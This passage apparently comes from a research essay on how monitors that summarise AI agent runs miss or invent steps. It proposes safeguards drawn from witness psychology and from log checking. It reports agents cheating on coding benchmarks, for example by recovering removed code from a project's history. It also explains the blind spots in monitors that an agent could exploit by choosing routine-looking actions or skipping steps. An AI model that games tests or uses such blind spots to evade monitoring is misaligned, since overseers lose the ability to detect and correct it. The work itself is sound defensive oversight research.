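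The test favoured summaries in other ways too. Most runs took no more than ten steps, so there was little to leave out, and a summary is unlikely to omit something as striking as disabling a firewall. The researchers scored whether the monitor flagged the task, not whether its account was accurate. All 52 tasks were malicious, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The summaries may have made monitors better at recognising malicious tasks, or just more suspicious.

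Seeing the whole run can also make harm look normal. In another of Tian's examples, an agent followed instructions to overheat a computer's processor and force a shutdown. A monitor that saw only the commands flagged them. A monitor that also had the task and the agent's reasoning concluded that "the overall sequence suggests" a legitimate stress test followed by a shutdown. This monitor wasn't using layered summaries, but like one that does, it could connect the steps into a story, and it produced an innocent one. It may have accepted the agent's account, matched the steps to a familiar pattern of system testing, or both.

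A monitor may also get more out of a summary than out of the full record, even though the summary contains less information. The guardrail in *When Actions Go Off-Task* uses summaries partly because current models have trouble interpreting long sequences of screenshots.

### A tool that makes actions look alike on purpose

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that deliberately removes much of what makes an action distinctive, yet finds misbehaviour nobody was looking for. It splits runs from several groups of agents, such as agents built on different models, into single actions. A model describes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. The tool turns these descriptions into embeddings, places similar ones close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person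 then clicks on points in those areas and reads the original actions.

The prompt tells the model to leave out file names, program names and other specifics, so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get nearly identical descriptions. This comes close to asking for the typical version of every action. But the prompt makes an exception for failures, "Never describe a failed action as if it succeeded." One of its examples is a command to move a file that doesn't exist, for which a good description includes the failure and a bad one states that the agent moved the file.

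This exception guards against a schema-driven error. Commands usually work, so a model that ignored the error message would describe the command as successful. Zhong and colleagues don't report how often the model followed the rule.

They tested the tool on three sets of coding tasks. On Commit0, where agents have to rewrite code that has been removed from a project, it revealed that some agents were recovering the original code from the project's saved history. Nobody had reported this problem before. After the organisers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The other two sets contained known forms of cheating. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, to reach the first confirmed case:

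| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Original actions instead of descriptions | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The generic descriptions helped in all three cases. Without them, the method did no better than chance on SWE-bench, and the map may group actions by project instead of by what the agent was doing.

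Programmers routinely look up a project's history, so a generic description of that action looks normal. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they explained the exploit. Hodoscope could find the cheating from ordinary descriptions because one group of agents looked up the history much more often than the others. The reviewer could also open the original action, which the last reader of a chain of summaries often can't do.

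The tool is much less suited to finding a single unusual event. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in one run may not form a visible cluster, and that the comparison weakens when all groups misbehave equally often. The descriptions also omit details that would identify some errors, so a refund for the wrong one of two orders would look just like a correct refund. The line about motive is another weak point because the model must infer why the agent acted and may assume the usual reason.

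A skipped step creates a different problem, because the map shows only actions that took place. If a new version of the shop's agent skipped the eligibility check in a third of refunds, the area for eligibility checks would be visibly thinner for that version, and a reviewer could investigate. If the agent skipped the check once in 1,000 refunds, the map would look almost the same.

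## What these errors do to an oversight pipeline

Schema-driven errors fall on unusual runs, which are the ones that oversight exists to find, so a monitor's average accuracy barely reflects them.

In an invented example, a company's agents complete 10,000 runs, 20 of which depart seriously from the correct procedure. The monitor reports correctly on 99% of the 9,980 ordinary runs and 70% of the 20 departures. Overall, 98.9% of its reports are correct, but the overseer never learns of six of the departures.

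A company that tried to raise average accuracy would probably work on the wrong problem. Improving accuracy on ordinary runs from 99% to 99.5% would raise the average by half a percentage point, while catching all six missed departures would raise it by only 0.06 points.

A clean report still lowers the chance of a serious departure in a run from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 1,650. But that rarity makes the missed departures hard to find by spot checks. A reviewer who reread 50 randomly chosen clean runs a week would find one about every 33 weeks.

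The 70% figure is an assumption, and measured rates vary widely. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged every skipped eligibility check, while GPT-5.6 described only about a quarter of impossible videos correctly. Advani suggests that judges do badly on some failures partly because they take a long, complex series of tool calls as evidence that the agent finished the task, even if none of the calls changed anything.

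### Adding a second monitor

The company could have a second model read every run, and send a run to a person if either monitor reports a problem. If each monitor misses 30% of departures and their misses are independent, both will miss 9%, or about two of the 20. If they share the same expectations and always miss the same departures, the second monitor adds nothing and the company still misses six. In general,

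share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where m is the share that each monitor misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

Recent studies find high correlations between the errors of different models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. This doesn't seem to be because some items are hard for every model. Among the strongest models tested, the correlation on these items hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard weaker models found each one.

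Better models may share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while human forecasters usually show a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

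A model's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people and two models judged safety-related material, such as whether an agent's plan was safe. The correlation was 0.60 between the two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model.

The table applies these correlations to the example, assuming that each reader misses 30% of the departures.

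| Two readers | Correlation of errors | Departures both miss, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitors | 0 | 1.8 |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| People and a model (Shi and colleagues) | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| Sonnet and Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | 0.60 | 4.3 |
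| Monitors with fully shared expectations | 1 | 6 |

A small model would probably miss more than 30% of departures, but it might still be the better second monitor. If it missed half of them, about 3.3 would get past both it and the first monitor, fewer than would get past two strong monitors with a correlation of 0.56. However, a weaker model would probably raise more false alarms.

Adding more monitors seems to help little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found about two effective votes among 32 models. People often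 disagree about these sentences too, so some of the answers counted as errors are probably defensible.

Asking the same model several times may be even less useful. Mohammadi sampled the step-checking judge three times on each run and took a majority vote. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases, none of the three samples flagged the run.

None of these studies measured correlations between reports on agents, and a correlation calculated over all runs can mislead. Suppose two monitors miss exactly the same six departures but make independent errors on ordinary runs. Across all 10,000 runs, the correlation between their errors is only 0.06, because ordinary runs dominate the calculation. The monitors would look almost independent, although the second catches no departure that the first misses. A company therefore needs to measure the correlation on departures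 alone, which takes far more than 20 examples.

### Scripts for misconduct

A monitor told to look for sabotage may make the opposite error, because that instruction primes a script for misconduct. If the shop's agent opens two other customers' orders before finding the right one, the monitor might report that the agent was "harvesting customer data". It might even add, falsely, that the agent saved the data, because that is the usual next step in a theft.

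Nobody appears to have measured how often monitors invent suspicious steps. The closest evidence is on false alarms, whose rate varies a great deal between models. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that flagged every clean refund in Mohammadi's test, gave only 15 different explanations in 400 verdicts. It seems to have reused a few stock accusations, although it usually named the right step when a run did contain a fault. The accusations may have come from the prompt, which listed the possible faults. But Qwen 2.5 14B had the same list and raised no false alarms when it checked every step, so the list alone doesn't explain the false accusations.

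Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when real departures are rare. Since the test had only 100 clean runs, Qwen's true rate could be as high as 3.6%. In the 10,000-run example, that rate would produce about 360 false accusations, which would take 180 hours to review at half an hour each, to find at most 20 real departures. The judge that read only the agent's reply flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, a rate that would produce about 3,300 false accusations in the same example.

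An invented step takes especially long to rule out. A reviewer can confirm a real deletion by finding one command, but has to search the whole transcript to establish that the agent never deleted anything. The accusation may also affect a person, such as a customer who loses an account or an employee whose instructions the agent followed. If most flags are false, reviewers may start to dismiss the real ones.

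A monitor can also detect a real fault but mislabel it. Of 50 runs that ended too early, Mohammadi's step-checking judge labeled 17 as unsupported claims and 11 as skipped checks. Even if such labels are defensible, an investigator who started from the wrong one could waste time, or could clear the agent of that error and miss the real fault.

Agreement between suspicious monitors is weak evidence that they are right, for the same reason that agreement between trusting monitors is. When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, 51% of their mistakes were false reports of a contradiction, although contradiction was the correct answer only 16.5% of the time.

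A false accusation does have one advantage over a false reassurance, which is that somebody will probably look into it.

### How a report affects its reader

People often incorporate false information about an event into their own account of it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. Across several experiments, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 1,242 people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave some of them misleading information about the accident. Those people were less accurate when asked what the slides had shown. FORRT's replication database lists a successful repeat from 2025 in its entry *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013), in *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation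 effect outside of the laboratory*, had interviewers suggest a fictional event to soldiers who had returned from Afghanistan. Seven months later, 26% reported having experienced it.

People are more likely to accept a false detail if they don't notice that it conflicts with what they remember. Typical details are therefore easy to accept, and people sometimes assume them without being told. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* describes an early study in which describing a car crash with a more violent verb, such as "smashed", changed how many people remembered broken glass, though there was none. A monitor's choice between "opened" and "broke into" might similarly affect what an overseer assumes the agent did next.

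An AI model can cause the same problem. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some of them then answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One question mentioned the robbers' car, a standard part of a robbery script, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

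Participants who were not asked such questions gave false answers about these details 10.8% of the time. The rate was 21.6% after a written survey, 26.8% after a scripted chatbot, and 36.4% after a chatbot based on a language model. The rate for the language model group was essentially the same a week later, and those participants were more confident in their false memories than people who had not been questioned.

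Chan and colleagues instructed their chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them, so it praised witnesses for remembering the car. Monitors have no such instruction, which limits the comparison. But if an overseer asks a monitor follow-up questions, the monitor could similarly justify and add detail to a step it invented.

An overseer also hasn't seen the run, so they have no memory of it for the report to distort. Jurors are a closer comparison. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* describes a mock trial in which participants heard false details during deliberation and later misremembered 18.6% of them as evidence from the trial. The figure was 27% for participants whose false details favoured the prosecution and 13% for those whose details favoured the defence. The two sets of details were different, so the prosecution's may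 have been more memorable. Still, an overseer who reads a report and then skims the transcript could similarly confuse which details came from which.

A report can also affect an overseer's immediate judgement. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help: three possible answers from Sonnet with short reasons, and a breakdown of the task into parts, most of which Gemini had filled in. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with Gemini's. On questions the models got right, people did better with help.

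The same happened when people judged agents' plans. With help, they recognised more of the safe plans as safe, but their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish causation. If the effect is real, an overseer who reads the monitor's report first is a less independent check on it. The correlation of 0.41 in the table would then be too optimistic an estimate for most pipelines, because it describes people who had not seen a model's answer.

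*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder result. Seeing a model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. The effect may depend on the form of the help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checking facts with an AI assistant relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, label and confidence, but not when they saw only the evidence it had found. A monitor's report usually resembles the first kind of help.

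A normal-looking procedure may be particularly persuasive. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking an agent that used a web browser. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. In the second study, which compared three designs, participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. One participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

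Overseers may also not know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' confidence ratings would therefore be of little use in deciding which runs to check again.

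### Training, audits, investigations and triage

The harm from a schema-driven error depends on how people use the report. No study has compared these uses, so this table's ranking from most to least exposed is a judgement based on who might catch the error and how far it can spread.

| Use | Typical error | Who might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Training signals | An agent gets a reward for a run in which it skipped a check | Usually nobody |
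| Audit evidence | The report certifies a check that never took place | An auditor who asks for the transcript |
| Incident reconstruction | The report gives the wrong actor, order or motive | Investigators, who have transcripts and reasons for doubt |
| Triage scores | A run with a departure gets too low a score | Usually nobody, but the score doesn't depend on an accurate description |

Developers already use models' judgements to train other models, often keeping only examples on which several judges agree. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors in a consistent direction don't. Training also reinforces whatever earns a reward. Suppose a monitor misreports 30% of skipped steps because it misses certain kinds of skip every time and catches the rest. An overseer sees the 30% average, but an agent in training can learn to skip the steps that the monitor always reports as done. In a related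 problem, Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it too.

Schema-driven errors also weaken audits, because an auditor often asks whether an agent followed the normal procedure, and the schema-driven answer is always yes. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory where an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all, and by chance its final numbers were close enough to pass. The researchers discovered this only by reviewing the steps. A report that the agent "averaged the flies' speeds" would have hidden the problem, and the correct-looking result would have given nobody a reason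 to doubt the report.

Reconstructing an incident requires more detail than any other use, so there are more chances for error. But investigators know that something unusual happened and can go back to the transcripts, as METR and Redwood Research did.

Triage is last because it only has to rank suspicious runs above ordinary ones, and a monitor can do that even if it describes them badly. It could arguably be placed higher, since low-scoring runs usually get no further attention and triage covers far more runs than any investigation. It would belong near the top if a company chose which runs to forward by reading short summaries instead of scores.

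### Reasons to expect little harm

There is a reasonable case that these errors will rarely matter. The most serious misconduct may be too striking for a monitor to mistake for ordinary work, just as witnesses remembered a woman robbing a bank. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers readily noticed defects when a check visibly failed. Such a failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

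This argument works if serious departures usually look serious. In the 10,000-run example, the 14 departures the monitor reported might include all the dramatic ones, such as a stolen database. But refunding the wrong customer 1,000 times could also do serious damage, and each refund would look routine.

People can correct a false report from the saved transcript, but only if they have a reason to open it and the time to understand it. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Another model given the records can also miss problems. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash read full transcripts and missed 12 of 27 safety violations that fixed rules had caught by checking the details of each tool call. When it also received the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two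 more false alarms.

Improving one monitor may help more than adding another, and the strongest reason is that models are improving. Claude Opus 5.5 filled none of the gaps in the eye-grading rules, even when its role encouraged it to. A monitor that missed 10% of departures instead of 30% would miss two of the 20 on its own, fewer than the four missed by both of two current monitors with a correlation of 0.56.

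But people could also become complacent and check less as monitors improve. Passi and Singh argue that complacency makes highly reliable agents harder to oversee. The share of serious misconduct that stands out could also fall as monitors get better at catching it, because an agent that wants to avoid detection can choose actions that look routine.

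## Safeguards from witness interviewing and from software logs

A company can change how it questions a monitor, just as police interviewers can change how they question a witness. The company also has an advantage over the police, because the log survives and a program can check the monitor's report against it. Nobody seems to have measured how much any safeguard reduces schema-driven errors in monitors' reports, so the evidence for each one comes from witnesses or from models doing related tasks.

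### A free account before specific questions

The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the *cognitive interview* to help witnesses remember more. The witness pictures the scene and tells the whole story without interruption, including details that seem unimportant. The interviewer may then ask for the events in reverse order or from another person's viewpoint. The interviewer leaves specific questions until the end.

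Across 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, the cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations compared with a control interview, and the number of incorrect details by 0.28. Accuracy was about the same, at 85% for the cognitive interview and 82% for the control. These totals cover errors of every kind, so they don't show whether typical but false details became rarer.

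The instruction to report everything carries over easily, since a monitor can make a run look normal just by leaving out the unusual details, though it makes the report longer. Picturing the scene again has no obvious use for a monitor that still has the transcript. Working backwards might be useful, because it interrupts the script. A monitor could start at the refund, find what authorised it in the log, and then look for what came before that. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

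Letting the witness speak first is harder to apply to AI models. Pansky and colleagues describe it as established wisdom that people's free accounts deserve more trust than their answers to directed questions. Models seem to report better when questioned directly. GPT-5.6 reported impossible videos far better when asked a specific question than when asked only to describe them. A company that relied on free reports alone would miss a great deal. It can get both kinds of report by asking for a free account, saving it, and only then asking specific questions.

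The wording of those questions can affect the answers. Witnesses who hear "Did you see the broken headlight?" are more likely to remember a headlight that was never there than witnesses who hear "a broken headlight". A monitor could be misled in the same way by "When did the agent check eligibility?", which presupposes that it did. A neutral version is "Did the agent compare the delivery date with the limit? If so, quote the step." Neutral wording takes no extra work, but it doesn't help with a step that the overseer never thinks to ask about.

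Long lists of questions can introduce errors of their own. McGregor (2019), in *Facilitating Descriptions for Unattended Persons*, had 72 people sit briefly with two strangers, told them to remember only one, and then had them describe both. One group wrote freely, another used a booklet with open prompts, and the third used a detailed form adapted from the one Interpol uses to identify disaster victims.

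| Method | Details reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | 13 | 95% |
| Open prompts | 31 | 94% |
| Detailed form | 40 | 86% |

The methods differed in accuracy overall (p = 0.041), but no two of them differed reliably from each other, so the drop to 86% is only suggestive. It seems to come mostly from the stranger whom people hadn't tried to remember. With the detailed form, they were about 20 percentage points less accurate about that person than about the other. People may feel that they should write something in an empty box, and if they have no memory to put there, a typical detail is the obvious candidate. (McGregor didn't measure how typical the errors were.)

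A monitor that has to fill in a checklist of steps is in a similar position. A list of possible faults helped the judge in the short runs of the trajectory-judge test, but a checklist is riskier when its steps leave little trace in the log.

### Saying less, or saying that it isn't there

Free accounts are more accurate than answers to questions, apparently because witnesses can leave out whatever they are unsure of, not because they use their own words. People answering questions usually feel obliged to answer them all. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith tested recall and multiple choice, each with and without the option to skip a question. Accuracy depended on the option to skip, and when people had it, their multiple-choice answers were as accurate as their recall.

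An overseer may therefore be able to ask specific questions about a step without losing accuracy, provided the monitor can answer that the transcript doesn't show it.

People also skip more when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a right answer earns *g* and a wrong one loses *l*. Answering pays only if the chance of being right is greater than

l / (g + l)

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the stakes are equal and about 91% when the penalty is ten times the reward. Koriat and Goldsmith used both ratios, and people were choosier about which answers they gave at ten to one. In a harsher version, a single wrong answer forfeited all the winnings. A quarter of the participants then made no errors, but the participants as a group also gave considerably fewer correct answers.

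The refund monitor in the Bayesian example found no eligibility check but still estimated a 71% probability that the agent had made one. It should report a check if falsely reporting one would do as much harm as leaving a real one unconfirmed, but if a false report would do ten times as much harm, it should report that it can't confirm a check. For most overseers, a false report would be far more harmful, and they can state this in the monitor's prompt.

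Whether the monitor can act on this depends on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Pansky and colleagues explain that when people are poor at this, answering selectively hardly improves their accuracy and makes them withhold many correct answers. Simply permitting children to say "I don't know", which they are often reluctant to do, has had mixed effects. In one study, telling them it was an acceptable answer reduced their errors on misleading questions. In another, they said it more often, but the share of correct answers didn't change.

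Models differ at least as much. In the eye-grading test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled most of the gaps even though it could answer "none", while Claude Opus 5.5 filled none of them. A company therefore needs to test whether its own monitor uses that answer. The main drawback is that people have to deal with more unanswered questions.

Witnesses can protect their accuracy by being vague. In Fisher's study of a filmed robbery, reports were about 90% accurate both soon after the film and 40 days later, because the later ones were less precise. The psychologist Ulric Neisser described people choosing "a level of generality at which they were not mistaken".

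Vagueness is sensible for a witness whose memory has faded, but dangerous for a monitor, because it can make an unusual act sound routine. "The agent updated the order" is true of an agent that falsified a delivery date. A monitor scored only on accuracy might learn to always write this way. A reasonable compromise is to allow vagueness about motives, which are often unclear from the transcript, but to require the verb and object used in the log for every action.

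### What the monitor reads and writes first

A fingerprint examiner who has already seen a suspect's prints may find matching features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Forensic scientists try to prevent this with *linear sequential unmasking*, in which the examiner studies the crime-scene evidence and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's prints and other information about the case. The examiner can change the record afterwards but has to document the change.

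A monitor could first read the agent's commands and their results, write an account, and only then receive the agent's messages and reasoning. The evidence from models is mixed on whether this helps. In Ghafouri's hospital study, models were clearly worse at detecting misreported values when they could read the agent's reasoning, but in Advani's customer-service tests, hiding the agent's words hardly helped.

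This method roughly doubles the reading. It can also make ordinary work look suspicious, since some actions make no sense without the task behind them. Using the same copy of a model for both passes is another problem, because models are less likely to accept a contradicting sentence once they have given their own answer. Having a fresh copy compare the first account with the added context would be safer.

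Monitors should probably also describe a run before they judge it. In an experiment by Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh, people read a murder story with two suspects, and some then wrote a prosecutor's closing speech against one of them. When the speech writers later recalled the story, they reported more incriminating details and made more incriminating errors about that suspect than about the other. In a more directly relevant experiment by Mather and Johnson, people who had dwelt on their feelings about an event later reported more schema-based intrusions than people who had gone over its details.

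A monitor that first assigns a suspicion score and then writes its report may likewise pick details to fit the score. Writing the report first takes no extra work, but it doesn't guarantee an independent description, because the model may have formed a judgement before it writes anything.

Police forces also try to get accounts on paper early. The *Self-Administered Interview* is a booklet that takes witnesses through parts of the cognitive interview without an interviewer. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 19 studies. Two of the five researchers had helped develop the booklet, which is free to use.

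Witnesses who completed the booklet reported more correct details than those who gave other kinds of first account (0.99 standard deviations), but also more incorrect ones (0.75). Compared with free recall, the booklet added about 23 correct details and three errors per witness. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower. In a later second account, witnesses who had completed the booklet reported more correct details than those who hadn't (0.56 standard deviations) and were about three percentage points more accurate. In roughly half of these later comparisons, the other witnesses had given no early account, so some of the benefit may come from writing anything down promptly.

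A monitor doesn't forget a transcript that is still in its context, so most of this benefit doesn't carry over. Early notes make more sense for a run too long to read at once. The monitor can write them as it reads each stretch, with step numbers so that a later reader can check them against the transcript. Without that check, a wrong note will survive as easily as a right one. The monitor's first account is also worth saving unchanged before anyone asks it follow-up questions, which takes almost no storage.

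Finally, police keep witnesses apart so that they don't adopt each other's mistakes. Two monitors should likewise write their reports without seeing each other's. A program can compare the events they list, and a person can check the transcript wherever the lists differ. This doubles the cost of monitoring, and agreement between the two monitors is only weak evidence that they are right, because even models from different companies tend to make the same errors.

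### Naming the source of every detail

A rape victim once identified the memory researcher Donald Thomson as her attacker. Thomson was giving a live television interview when the attack happened, and she had apparently been watching it just beforehand. She remembered his face correctly but attached it to the wrong event, which psychologists call a *source-monitoring* error.

D. Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson showed in 1989 that changing the question can prevent some of these errors. People who have read a misleading text about a scene often say yes when asked whether details from the text were in the scene. This effect disappeared when Lindsay and Johnson instead asked participants where each item came from. Participants read the text immediately after seeing the scene, so the method may work less well with witnesses whom the police question weeks later.

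Monitors can mistakenly report an agent's claim, or their own inference, as an event in the log. To prevent this, the company can require monitors to label each statement as coming from a tool call, a tool result, the agent's message, the agent's reasoning, somebody else's message, or inference. A judge in AGENTREWARDBENCH wrote that an agent had "applied the filter". With this rule, the judge would have had to label that as the agent's claim or find a step in which it happened.

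Unlike police, software can verify such a label. The monitor gives a step number and an exact quotation for every claim. A program opens that step, confirms that the words are there, and reads the source type from the log instead of trusting the monitor's label. The check takes little compute, although the reports become longer. Models seem able to cite the right step, since GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact tool call behind 93 of 100 messages in the Hugging Face investigation.

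The step number is important because a transcript with 100 nearly identical refunds may contain the same sentence 100 times, and a quotation from the wrong refund would still match in a search of the whole file. Screenshots are harder to check because they have no text to match exactly. The monitor can point to a region of the image, but somebody still has to interpret it. Comparison with the log cannot detect a faked tool call, because the log itself contains the fake call.

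Exact matching reliably stops invented quotations, but a monitor can still cite a real quotation for a false claim. The shop's policy page contains the line "Refunds within 30 days of delivery." A monitor could quote this line as evidence that "the agent confirmed that the order was eligible", and the program would accept it. A second model could judge whether the quotation establishes the claim, seeing only those two and not the normal steps around them. Leaving out those steps may remove part of what made the claim plausible, though the second model could still share the first one's expectations.

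Quotation checks also don't catch omissions. If the agent opened two other customers' orders and the monitor leaves this out, every quotation in the report can still be genuine.

### Rules for the steps that must be there

A missing step leaves nothing to quote, but a program can search for it. For the shop, the rule might be that every refund on an order *o* at time *t* needs an earlier, successful eligibility check on the same order:

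refund(o, t) ⇒ there is a check(o, s, passed) with s < t

This one line catches a skipped check, a check made after the refund and a check made on the wrong order. The program can't fill in a missing check from a general idea of how refunds go, as a monitor might. The best evidence for such rules comes from *Claw-Eval*, in which a model missed nearly half of the safety violations that fixed rules caught.

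Somebody has to write the rules, and agents have to record their work in a form that the program can check against them. If the shop's agent compares the dates without recording the comparison, the program will flag every refund. The shop could solve this by giving the agent a separate tool for eligibility checks. It could also make the payment tool block any refund without a recorded check, which would be better than reporting the problem afterwards.

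Rules cover only the steps that somebody foresaw. An agent satisfies the rule above even if it changes the delivery date first, then runs the check and gets a positive result. Agents that do research or write software often have no fixed procedure, so few steps may be required in every run.

For such work, a program can instead list expected steps that did not occur. It counts what agents did in earlier, comparable runs and shows the overseer any common step missing from this one. The list works better as a few lines beside the report than as an alarm, which would go off too often. If a task has 20 usual steps and each occurs independently in 99% of runs, about 18% of ordinary runs will lack at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

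A program should fill in this list, because a model would be prone to the same error as McGregor's participants were with their form. Even when a program fills it in, the list gives the overseer a script, and somebody who sees every usual step present may not look for an unusual one that was added, such as an email with the customer database attached. The program should therefore also list rare actions that the agent took. If most agents have started to skip a check, skipping it will look normal in the counts, so people need to review the list from time to time.

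### The refund report rewritten

The monitor originally reported that the agent had "confirmed that the order was eligible". Here is the same run under the new rules, with invented log entries.

| Source | Exact words in the log | Statement in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2, tool result | "One account matches name and email" | The agent matched the customer's name and email to an account |
| Step 4, tool result | "Delivered 14 May" | The agent retrieved the order, including its delivery date |
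| Step 6, tool result | "Refunds within 30 days of delivery" | The agent opened the refund policy |
| Rule check | No matching entry | The log shows no eligibility check before the refund |
| Step 7, tool call | "Issue refund, 2 June, £48" | The agent issued a refund of £48 |
| Step 8, message | "We have refunded £48" | The agent told the customer the amount |

The fourth row comes from the program, so it doesn't depend on whether the monitor noticed the gap. It also leaves open what the agent may have worked out silently. The overseer can see that the agent issued the refund 19 days after delivery, well within the limit. There is no money to recover, but the shop has an agent that skips checks, and its next refund may be for an order past the limit.

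The new report takes longer to read than a smooth six-sentence summary. A company could show it in full only for actions that are hard to reverse and keep the rest a click away. Showing raw evidence beside the summary may also help people judge for themselves. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, evidence helped people do this when they saw it alone.

If the monitor alone chooses which log lines to show as evidence, it could leave out lines that contradict its report. A fixed rule, such as always showing the two steps before and after a payment, is safer.

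### Reading whole transcripts and planting events

Some errors will pass every check on the report, and a person can find them only by reading the transcript. This person should choose runs at random, including runs the monitor labeled normal, and write down what happened in each before opening the monitor's report.

This is the only safeguard here that can find a kind of departure nobody had imagined, but it is slow. In the example with 10,000 runs, a reviewer who read 50 clean runs a week would have about a one-in-five chance of finding none of the missed departures in a year. Reading more of the runs that involve payments, deletions or new permissions would improve the odds, as long as the company also keeps a purely random sample. People have schemas too, and a tired reviewer may overlook the same missing check.

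Planting events is a much faster way to estimate what the monitor misses. The company edits real transcripts to include something unusual and sends them through the monitoring system with the others. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. If the reports miss 30 of 100 planted events, the true miss rate for events of that kind is probably between 22% and 40%. If they miss 120 of 400, the range narrows to 26–35%.

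The planted departures should include dull ones, such as a skipped check or a refund on the wrong one of two orders, because witnesses and models seem to do best on striking ones. The company should pair each edited run with its unedited version so that it can calculate D. It should also record separately whether the report described the event correctly, whether the run reached a person, and whether that person acted. A monitor that flags a run for the wrong reason would then no longer count as a complete success. Published metrics on synthetic attacks mostly leave out whether the description was correct.

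Planting events takes time because it requires careful editing. The company also needs a register of the planted events, or someone may suspend a real customer's account over an invented fraud. The estimate covers only the kinds of event that somebody thought to plant.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Another kind of monitor examines a model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI already uses simple detectors of this kind as one layer of its system. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic wants more of them because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable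 enough to be a main safeguard.

The simplest tools may help little with schema-driven errors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A refund with a skipped check contains no harmful text for these methods to find.

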